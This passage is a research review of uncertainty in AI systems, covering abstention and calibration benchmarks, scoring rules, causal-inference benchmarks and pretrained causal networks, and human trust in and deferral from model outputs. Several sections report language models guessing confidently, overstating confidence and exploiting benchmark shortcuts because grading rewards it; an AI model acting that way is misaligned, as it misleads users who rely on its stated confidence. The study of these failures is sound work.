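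A second benchmark pairs solvable and unsolvable versions of each question, and a model scores only if it handles both correctly. Results depended on why the question was unanswerable. When the question didn't fit the image, sparse-feature steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best of any method. When only the right option was missing, steering raised the score from 24.6% to 30.2%, but a simple threshold on token probabilities reached 41.3%. A single "abstain" direction is therefore unlikely to cover every reason for abstaining.

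### Confidence stated during reasoning

An agent working through a long problem needs to notice a mistake before building on it. Some developers prompt models to state their confidence after each step, so that a low number can trigger a recheck. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tests whether the stated confidence falls when an error occurs, and whether a low number leads the model to fix the error.

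Four open models solved school and competition maths problems. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and in all the steps so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each solution without seeing these ratings. On a benchmark with known errors, it found the exact step 85% of the time.

Across 2,017 solutions with errors, the models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made a mistake. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Stated confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% in the other models. Later steps are more often wrong, so Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution. Stated confidence then had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561, at or near chance.

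For the second question, Theron cut solutions off right after the first error, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. Making the same replacement after correct steps showed how a false alarm would affect accuracy. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right final answer.

| Model | Wrong step, marked 95% | Wrong step, marked 10% | Sound step, marked 95% | Sound step, marked 10% |
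|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Inserting doubt raised the success rate after an error by 3.7 to 22.5 points, though the largest gain comes from only 25 problems. Both markings have the same format, so the number must have made the difference. A plain sentence saying that the step contained an error worked even better, with success rates from 13.3% to 43.0%.

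Low confidence marks also hurt performance when the reasoning was sound. When the prompt told models to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below 50%, marking a sound step with low confidence lowered Llama's score by 22.8 points. Under that instruction, Llama showed signs of reconsidering in about 92% of continuations marked with 10% confidence, whether the step was wrong or sound, so the mark triggered a review but did not help the model judge whether one was needed.

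A developer could use a separate checker to insert the doubt. If a share π of its warnings are correct, they help on average when

π × (gain on wrong steps) > (1 − π) × (loss on sound steps)

For Llama, a correct warning gains 10.2 points and a false alarm loses 13.0, so at least 56% of warnings must be correct to break even. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. These thresholds may be too low, because they compare doubt with a forced confidence of 95%, not with the model's own stated confidence. With its own stated confidence, Llama recovered from 13.4% of errors, which reduces the gain to 7.4 points. If Llama does as well on sound steps with its own confidence as with 95%, about 64% of warnings must be correct. False alarms also accumulate. If each sound step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, only 77% of solutions get through five such steps without one.

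### How both results can hold

A model can act on a confidence signal that is often wrong. Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested whether confidence affects behaviour. Theron tested that too, with the inserted numbers, and got a similar answer. The negative result is about a different question, whether an actual error affects the number the model states.

Kumaran and colleagues' data show that a confidence measure can influence a model's behavior even when it is less accurate than another measure. Verbal confidence was worse than the probability-based measure at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for the probability-based measure.

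The experiments also differ in ways that could matter. Kumaran and colleagues used mostly larger models that recalled a fact and output a single token, and they asked for verbal confidence in a separate run, with the finished answer in the prompt. Theron's models had 7 to 15 billion parameters and rated each step while still writing the solution. Theron did not measure the models' token probabilities or activations, which might have signaled errors that the stated ratings did not reflect. Theron also did not ask the models to review the same steps in a fresh prompt, which would show whether they have trouble checking the work in general or only while still writing it. Neither study covers models trained to reason at length, which often backtrack without an inserted prompt.

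### Why grading rewards guessing

Models may give overconfident answers partly because training and testing give them little reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that these evaluations often score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a 1% chance beats abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, the expected score of a guess is

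p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Two hypothetical models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one guesses and is right 10% of the time, while the other abstains. The guessing model gets 64 right and 36 wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the guessing model scores 28 and the abstaining model scores 60.

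The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, because it strengthens whatever earns more reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know". If that reward is r, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, then answering earns more on average only when p, the probability of being right, exceeds r. Setting r too high would teach a model to abstain on questions it could usually answer. The paper reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

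Other methods train models to use a special abstention token or to abstain when their sampled answers differ in meaning. *I-CALM* (2026) lists several of these methods and cites evidence that training on human preferences can make models' language more overconfident.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A reward for abstaining builds one threshold into the model. Users who face different costs may prefer an accurate confidence level, so that they can set their own. A proper scoring rule is a reward whose expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared error. With q for the stated confidence, and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

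−(q − y)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of −0.24, while stating 100% gives −0.40. Many natural-looking rewards don't favor stating the true probability. If a model received its stated confidence q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one, stating 60% would give an average reward of 0.52 and stating 100% would give 0.60, so training would push every confidence above 50% to 100%.

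Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could give an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and receive the maximum reward. Adding a point for a right answer closes it:

reward = y − (q − y)²

When the stated confidence equals the true probability p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability accurately. The deliberately wrong answer now earns 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of being right.

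This calculation shows what the reward favours, but training may not achieve it. A model could still learn only to state its average accuracy on each topic. The reward also applies only to the stated number, so the model might report 30% and then carry on with its task as if the answer were certain.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that penalises wrong answers. All but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

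The benchmark also reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The table includes the rates that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave in September for two OpenAI models.

| Model | Effort setting | Reported in 2026 | Guessing rate |
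|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | September | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the September rates are not strictly comparable with the later ones. Even so, leading models differ widely in how they respond when they lack an answer.

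A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate alone does not show good self-knowledge. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, first with a rate of 1%.

The net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, helps separate the two. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 with a guessing rate of 11%, which implies that it answers about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 and answers 68% correctly, so it must answer about 22% wrongly, which gives a guessing rate of roughly 69%. Fable gives more right answers, but Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

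## Can foundation models answer causal questions reliably?

People also use foundation models to study cause and effect outside the model. They may ask a language model whether a drug works or what effect a policy would have had. Or they may give a table of data to a network pretrained on simulated causal systems and have the network estimate the effect.

### Reasoning or recall

A language model can answer that smoking causes lung cancer because the claim appears in its training text. Zečević and colleagues (2023) called language models "causal parrots" that talk about causes without reasoning about them. *Uncertainty in Causality* (Cui, Mouchel and Faltings, 2025) likewise attributes models' false and contradictory causal claims mainly to memorised patterns.

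Jin and colleagues designed CLadder, a benchmark they released in 2023, to rule out recall. A program draws a causal graph, fills in probabilities, computes the right answer and writes the problem as a yes-or-no question. Some questions use invented words, so knowledge of the world can't help. For example, a question might state that "wib" directly affects "zorp", give some probabilities, and ask whether making wib happen would raise the chance of zorp. The program can also produce new questions at any time, which should protect against memorised answers as effectively as using questions written after a model's training cutoff.

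Early models scored slightly above chance on CLadder, while reasoning models in 2026 regularly exceed 90%. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, because new questions generated by the same program follow the same patterns. In questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question includes seven probabilities. This shortcut would fail on the hospital example, because comparing the raw recovery rates of 58% and 72% gives the wrong answer.

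A random forest, a simple classifier, answered 87% of CLadder questions correctly using only surface features of the text. Four open language models scored between 52% and 64% before training on CLadder, and above 94% after training on 16,000 of its questions. Copies of the benchmark are widely available online, so newer commercial models have probably trained on some of them.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing one or all of the probabilities left accuracy 11 to 21 points above chance, although the answer could no longer be calculated. The tests that removed one probability are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the remaining probability is 90%, the missing one is probably lower, and a sensible guess beats a coin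 toss. Models can't guess this way when all the probabilities are gone, though everyday knowledge may help with questions about familiar things. The sensitivity to wording is harder to justify. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance, on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. I would not conclude from this that they cannot reason about counterfactuals.

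The prompts asked for one-word answers, which may explain part of the failure, since models of this generation have resolved open geometry conjectures. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench has exploitable patterns too. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the question generator secret, or at least comparing every language model with a simple classifier trained on the same public data.

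### Designing a real study

To answer a causal question, applied researchers have to choose a study design, decide which variables to adjust for, and estimate the effect. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) tested these steps in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, using 174 questions from published political science studies and textbooks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3, since superseded, each question with the data, a description of the variables and a way to run code.

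| Design | What it relies on | Questions | Design right | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in a treated and an untreated group | 67 | 94% | 60% |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as narrow election wins and losses | 44 | 95% | 11% |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | Similar treated and untreated cases | 40 | 40% | 30% |
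| Instrumental variable | Something that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way | 22 | 86% | 36% |

Across the questions, which included one randomised trial, the model chose the right design for 81% but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. The second figure is low partly because of a difference in labels. In 28 of the discontinuity questions, the model called the effect at the cut-off a "local" average effect where the answer key used "conditional", a difference that need not change the calculation. Accepting "local" as correct would raise the 38% to at most 54%.

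Another 24 errors came from one group of textbook questions about home visits to infants. The model treated the data as a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing. Sawarni and colleagues attribute this to the word "assignment" in the question. The model may also have recalled that the original programme was a randomised trial. A researcher later removed some of the treated children from the data to create a test for adjustment methods. On the other 150 questions, the model chose the right design 94% of the time.

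More seriously, the model left out necessary control variables in 42 of the 174 analyses. For instance, when asked how gender quotas in parliament affect health spending, it adjusted for none of the five country characteristics in the answer key.

The numerical estimates were better than the specifications. The median error was 13.5%, and only two estimates were significant with the opposite sign to a significant reference result. But some of these studies may have been in the model's training data, and readers can't judge from a plausible number whether the design behind it was valid.

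### Training on simulated causal systems

The second approach uses a network built for tables of data. Stith and colleagues call it a causal foundation model and describe its training as a loop:

1. Draw a random structural causal model, including which variables affect which, through what equations, and with how much noise.
2. Run the equations to generate a dataset in which each simulated person has one treatment and one outcome.
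3. Set the treatment to each value in turn and use the same equations to calculate the true effect.
4. Show the network only the dataset from step 2, and adjust its weights so that it gives the true effect a higher probability.

With the hospital equations, step 2 would produce a table in which treated patients recover less often, and step 3 would give a true effect of plus ten points. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the correct range of effects. The loss is 0.7 if q is 50% and 3.0 if q is 5%. Simulation is necessary because real data never include the same person's outcome both with and without treatment.

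Across many such systems, the network does best by learning to infer what a Bayesian would if each dataset came from these simulations. A user then supplies a real dataset as context, and the network outputs a distribution over possible effects without changing its weights.

Stith and colleagues compared three of these models with standard estimators. They used simulated outcomes based on real records from a job-training study, with comparison groups from two US surveys, CPS and PSID. The simulation left no confounders unmeasured. The table shows the error in the estimated average effect as a share of the true effect.

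| Method | Error, CPS | Error, PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN (pretrained) | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN (pretrained) | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM (pretrained) | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Debiased machine learning | 34% | 29% | 30 minutes |
| Weighting by the probability of treatment | 15% | 8% | Not reported |

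CausalPFN was competitive with the standard methods and far faster, although the times exclude its pretraining. Its error on individual effects was within 3% of the best standard method's. The other two pretrained models estimated effects close to zero, as did some standard methods not shown here.

### Intervals that miss the true effect

An accurate estimate can still come with a misleading interval. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) simulated patients from two real medical datasets, again with every confounder measured, in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*. The table shows results for a procedure that may affect the risk of pancreatitis. The standard method fits a logistic regression and averages its predictions with the treatment switched on and off.

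| Patients | CausalPFN: width of 95% interval | CausalPFN: coverage | Standard: width | Standard: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.2 points | 76% | 20.6 points | 95% |
| 500 | 9.1 points | 67% | 13.0 points | 95% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 54% | 9.1 points | 95% |

CausalPFN's coverage fell as the data grew because its intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Its average error stayed at about three points, half the size of the true effect. Even without this bias, the intervals would have been too narrow, covering the true effect only 84% of the time. In the second scenario, on chemotherapy for breast cancer, coverage with 1,000 patients was 68% for CausalPFN and 95% for the standard method. One other conventional method reached only 75%. Stith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Mourao and colleagues calibrated CausalPFN first.

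Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, suggest a possible source of this bias. They measured confounding in the simulated training data as the true effect minus the raw difference between treated and untreated groups. This quantity is 10 − (−14) = 24 points in the hospital example, but it was concentrated near zero in the training data. Training on these data gives a network a prior that favors little confounding, so it may adjust too little even for observed confounders.

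Their remedy corrects the network's predictions using each patient's probability of treatment, π. With A equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, the correction to the effect is the average of

(A − π) / (π(1 − π)) × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

Suppose a network ignores severity and predicts recovery for 58% of patients if treated and 72% if not. The 100 treated mild patients actually recover 32 points more often than predicted. They had only a 20% chance of treatment, so each counts five times. The 400 treated severe patients recover 8 points less often than predicted and count 1.25 times each. Together they change the estimate for treating everyone by

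(100 × 5 × 0.32 − 400 × 1.25 × 0.08) / 1,000 = 0.12

which raises it from 58% to 70%. The same calculation for untreated patients lowers 72% to 60%, so the estimated effect becomes the correct ten points.

Melnychuk and colleagues apply this correction to the network's full range of plausible predictions. They report that the resulting uncertainty matches that of standard estimators in large samples and is well calibrated in smaller ones compared with other Bayesian methods. The match is only approximate for TabPFN, the general-purpose network they used. With more than 5,000 training cases, one of their error measures began to rise again, apparently because TabPFN estimates treatment probabilities poorly when they are close to 0 or 1.

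Newer models may need less correction. *MediPFN* (2026), which estimates direct and indirect effects, reports 91.7% coverage for nominal 95% intervals in a test with a shifted mix of data.

### What more data cannot settle

All these tests assume that the dataset contains every confounder, in which case data from more patients reduces the epistemic uncertainty about the effect. If a confounder is missing, two causal systems with different effects can produce exactly the same data, and adding any number of patients won't show which one is correct. Stith and colleagues treat the resulting uncertainty as epistemic uncertainty that only an intervention could reduce. Cui and colleagues use the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether a causal link exists at all.

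A pretrained network's answer depends on the simulations it was trained on. CausalPFN was trained only on systems whose confounders are all measured, so with enough data it converges on one answer, even if a hidden confounder makes that answer wrong. Do-PFN's training systems include hidden confounders, so its uncertainty can remain wide. Stith and colleagues cite this allowance for hidden confounders as one reason that Do-PFN does worse when there are none.

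Sensitivity analysis estimates how far a hidden confounder of a given strength could shift the estimated effect. In the hospital example, adjusting for severity gave an effect of ten percentage points. Suppose that having help at home also raises the recovery rate by up to 20 points, whether or not a patient takes the drug. Suppose too that, among equally ill patients, the share with help differs by up to 20 points between the treated and untreated groups. This hidden confounder could then shift the estimate by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or four points, in either direction.

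| Patients | 95% interval, no hidden confounder | Interval allowing for the hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 to 16.4 | −0.4 to 20.4 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 to 10.6 | 5.4 to 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 to 10.2 | 5.8 to 14.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 6 to 14 |

More patients shrink the first interval to a point, but the second never becomes narrower than eight points.

The analyst can't estimate the four-point limit from the data, so they have to defend it, and one way is to compare it with the bias from a measured confounder. Severe illness changes recovery by 40 points, and its frequency differs by 60 points between treated and untreated patients. Together, these differences account for the whole 24-point bias in the raw comparison. A hidden confounder less than half as strong could explain away the drug's entire benefit.

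Jesson and colleagues (2021) instead assume a limit on how much a hidden confounder could change a person's odds of treatment. Their method turns that limit into a range of possible effects, which is wider for people unlike those in the data. Stith and colleagues describe two pretrained networks that output bounds. One, by Javurek and colleagues, outputs sensitivity bounds directly. The other, IV-ICL, gives bounds when an instrumental variable is available but some confounders may be hidden.

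### Refusing to estimate

Sometimes even a range would be too wide to use, and it is better for the system to refuse to answer. It can check for this before estimating anything. The user declares a causal graph showing how the treatment was assigned, which variables affect which, and where hidden common causes may exist. A program then applies Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules that, as Stith and colleagues explain, yields a formula for any effect the graph identifies. If there is no formula, the program refuses and reports which assumption is missing. It can also refuse if the data contain no comparable treated and untreated people, for example because every severe patient took the drug.

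Fixed rules suit the first check better than a trained network, because whether an effect is identifiable depends on the assumptions, not on patterns in the data. But the rules can only enforce what the user declares. If the hospital's analyst overlooks help at home and lists severity as the only confounder, the analysis will pass the check and the program will report a benefit of ten points. A language model could suggest confounders the analyst missed, but given GPT-5.3's record of omitting controls, someone who knows how the hospital chooses treatments would still have to check the list.

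## Do these methods improve decisions in practice?

A list of possible confounders or a confidence score affects a decision only when someone acts on it. Measures such as AUROC and coverage describe a method itself, but whether the method helps depends on how many mistakes people and AI agents make when they use it and how much extra work it takes.

### What users think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people. Participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, but not the model's probabilities, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

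The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 or 0.60 for the participants' estimates. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors.

In a second round, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's real confidence, and people's estimates followed the wording. To simulate a model that hedges accurately, the researchers then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Knowing when to doubt the model was of little use to people who had no better answer. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's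 answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

A warning might help more if users can look things up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were right. Participants could follow the model's links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by their probability.

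None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and 62% to 65% with one. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Showing scores for each step made people check less. The share who followed a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the share who searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. The researchers suggest that participants felt they could judge the answer from the scores alone.

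The scores in that study may have been too poor to help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this by comparing ideal warnings with those a real model would give. The 210 participants read recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one and places it. They then said whether they would accept the move.

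| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

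The ideal hedges in the third row require already knowing the right answers, so no real system could produce them. Compared with the description alone, the model's own hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points, but of right moves by nearly 19. Only 36% of the recorded moves were right. At that rate, people would judge about 56% of moves correctly with the description alone, 54% with the model's hedges and 67% with the ideal ones. The model's uncertainty predicted its errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55, so its hedges were not much better than random. A plain description of what the model had done helped more than its hedges and required no uncertainty estimate.

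More encouragingly, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people decided more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets. Explaining the uncertainty seems to add less. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

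### Learning from a model's mistakes

People can also judge a model by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who learned the true answers relied less on an unhelpful model. But even after they heard that the model had argued for a false position four times in a row, it still persuaded those who were unsure of their own answer 61% of the time and those who were very confident 21% of the time. Without feedback, models changed people's minds in 89% of final trials when they were unsure and 44% when they were confident. People who ask a chatbot a question often never learn the true answer, so the figures without feedback are probably closer to everyday use.

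Showing people an answer at all may be part of the problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy helped only partly. One interpretation in the paper is that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. If so, withholding a doubtful answer should work better than attaching a warning to it.

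### Passing uncertain cases to a specialist

In medicine and law, a system can withhold its answer and pass the case to someone qualified. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Decision2Care on the records of 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases. At each step, the agent gives a probability for every option instead of writing text. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tests epilepsy drug recommendations on two groups of cases, and *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* simulates referrals to a dermatologist. For each of 1,000 past cases, Saka's system predicts from the facts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

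| Task | Passed to a human | Errors on the rest | Errors if nothing is passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnosis | 51% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| Epilepsy drugs, group A | 86% | 3% | 30% |
| Epilepsy drugs, group B | 82% | 1% | 25% |
| Skin lesions | 20% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| Human-rights cases | 86% | 3.2% | 10.2%, by always predicting a violation |

Errors fall sharply in every row, but often because the system decides very few cases. Accepting slightly more errors can let it decide many more. With a lower threshold, the epilepsy system kept 33% and 40% of cases, with error rates of 6% and 4%, respectively. If the score separates right from wrong answers poorly, reducing errors means discarding many more valid answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half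 of its valid answers.

The legal result is weaker than it looks. Saka works for a legal AI company, and the system in the table analyzes the cases by word frequency, without a language model. The method was also meant to certify a limit on errors for each kind of ruling. For cases where the court found no violation, errors exceeded the limit in 46% of random splits of the data, because such cases were rare.

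Saka tested language models separately on 200 cases, half of them violations. Claude Opus 4.8 decided about 51% of the cases by itself, and its wrong decisions made up 7.3% of all cases. Combining its scores for each paragraph with Bayesian formulas reduced these figures to about 21% and 4.7%. Saka calls the combination safer because fewer errors escape review. But the error rate among the cases it decided, calculated from these figures, rose from about 14% to 22%, so the improvement came from deciding fewer cases.

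Passing a case to a doctor may not improve the diagnosis, because doctors also make mistakes. Decision2Care kept about 269 admissions and got four wrong, which leaves roughly 70 errors among the 277 it passed on. We do not know how many of these a doctor would correct. In an earlier test that Bao and colleagues cite, four physicians correctly diagnosed 78% of a sample of similar admissions, while Decision2Care scored 85% on the same mix of diseases.

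Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include the reviewer in the calculation. If the system decides a share c of cases with accuracy a, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, the overall accuracy is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · h

The study tested this method on 750 audits of patient records, assuming that human reviewers are 90% accurate. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. The target was 76%, and the study chose confidence thresholds that reached 81% on development cases to leave a margin. GPT-5.4 then needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which cases to send. If cases were sent at random, reaching 81% would require reviewing about 48% of them with either model. Confidence scores therefore substantially reduced the review needed,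 if reviewers are as accurate as assumed.

*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* found that explanations added almost nothing to such decisions. It used the records of 5,000 intensive-care patients to test a rule that combined a model's confidence with the quality of its explanation and its agreement with guidelines. Within each model, the rule selected nearly the same patients as confidence alone, with at least 99.4% agreement. The computed quality of an explanation also did not correlate with how useful physicians found it.

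A model's confidence is a poor guide when a case lacks information and the model does not detect this. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information from medical questions. Human reviewers judged that the model should abstain in 78% of the cases they labelled, but it often answered anyway.

All these results come from past, synthetic or simulated cases. A live trial could turn out differently, because reviewers work under time pressure and may see the system's suggestion before they form their own view. Bao and colleagues call for prospective trials, as does *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which points out that unnecessary referrals can delay care and that there is no clinically validated standard for when a referral is right.

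### How errors add up in agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps, often without a person checking each one, so small error rates compound. If each step has a 98% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is about 67%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calculates that even with a 99% chance per step, the chance that 50 steps all succeed is 61%.

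Errors in real tasks depend on one another, which can make these figures badly wrong. Suppose again that each of 20 steps succeeds in 98% of tasks. Only 2% of tasks fail if the same tasks go wrong at every step, but 40% fail if no task contains more than one error. Confidence scores for single steps could be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so they are not enough to calculate the chance that the whole task succeeds.

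An operator might still use uncertainty to decide when to step in. Li, Duan and colleagues (*From Uncertainty to Action*, 2026) tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, on three simulated benchmarks. In AppWorld the agent writes code to operate apps, in ALFWorld it does household tasks described in text, and in WebShop it buys products. The researchers took 1,864 recorded runs, returned to every step except the last, inserted a message and let the agent finish. They did this with four kinds of help: the agent's own reflection, a critique, an action written by a stronger model, and advice drawn from past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

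On AppWorld, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty scores detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but no score reliably identified the step at which to intervene. When the intervention was advice drawn from past failures, P(True) performed best, yet its ranking of the steps in a failing run had a typical correlation of only 0.15 with how much the advice would help at each step.

Help messages can also hurt performance. A message at a random step of a run that would otherwise have succeeded lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen.

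Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured effects of intervening, and limited how often it could disturb successful runs. The table shows task scores in percent for this monitor and for a simple rule that intervenes when perplexity is high, with one intervention allowed while the agent works.

| Benchmark and agent | No help | Perplexity rule | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
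| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The monitor raised scores by 7.8 points on average, including tests in which it looked back over a finished run. Uncertainty estimates contributed little to the largest gain in the table, because stepping in once in every run already raised Qwen's score on ALFWorld to 69.0. On AppWorld, the same policy lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, so the decision about when to step in mattered a great deal there.

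The monitor needed less computation than the earlier methods to achieve the same improvement, but this comparison excludes the work of building it. Building it requires rerunning the agent from every step, and repeating this for each new benchmark, agent and kind of help. The monitor also needs token probabilities, which commercial interfaces often don't provide. Verbal confidence was a poor substitute, since Gemma's stated confidence was 100% at 86% of its steps.

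Asking the user is sometimes better than any of these corrections. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order". Asking which order they mean removes the uncertainty about their goal, but asking for the delivery address doesn't help if both orders share it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes choosing questions by how much they are expected to reduce this uncertainty.

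By default, models generate few clarifying questions. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed their puzzle with images of the board, GPT-4.1 responded with a clarifying question to 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 to 6.2% and GPT-5 to 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well targeted, occurring on 22% of the turns where the original player had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of other turns. The replays did not continue the game, so they don't measure how many mistakes the questions would have prevented.

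### Does finding a cause show where to make a repair?

Causal interpretability can be tested in a similar way. If activation patching shows which layer carries a fact, a developer might expect that layer to be the best place to change it. Model editing changes a fact by altering a few weights, for example so that the model's output puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the expectation with causal tracing, the form of patching that corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise and restores one activation at a time. They first predicted each edit's success from the layer they edited, then added the tracing result for that fact, which explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. Tracing the fact would therefore have given a developer almost no help in choosing a layer to edit.

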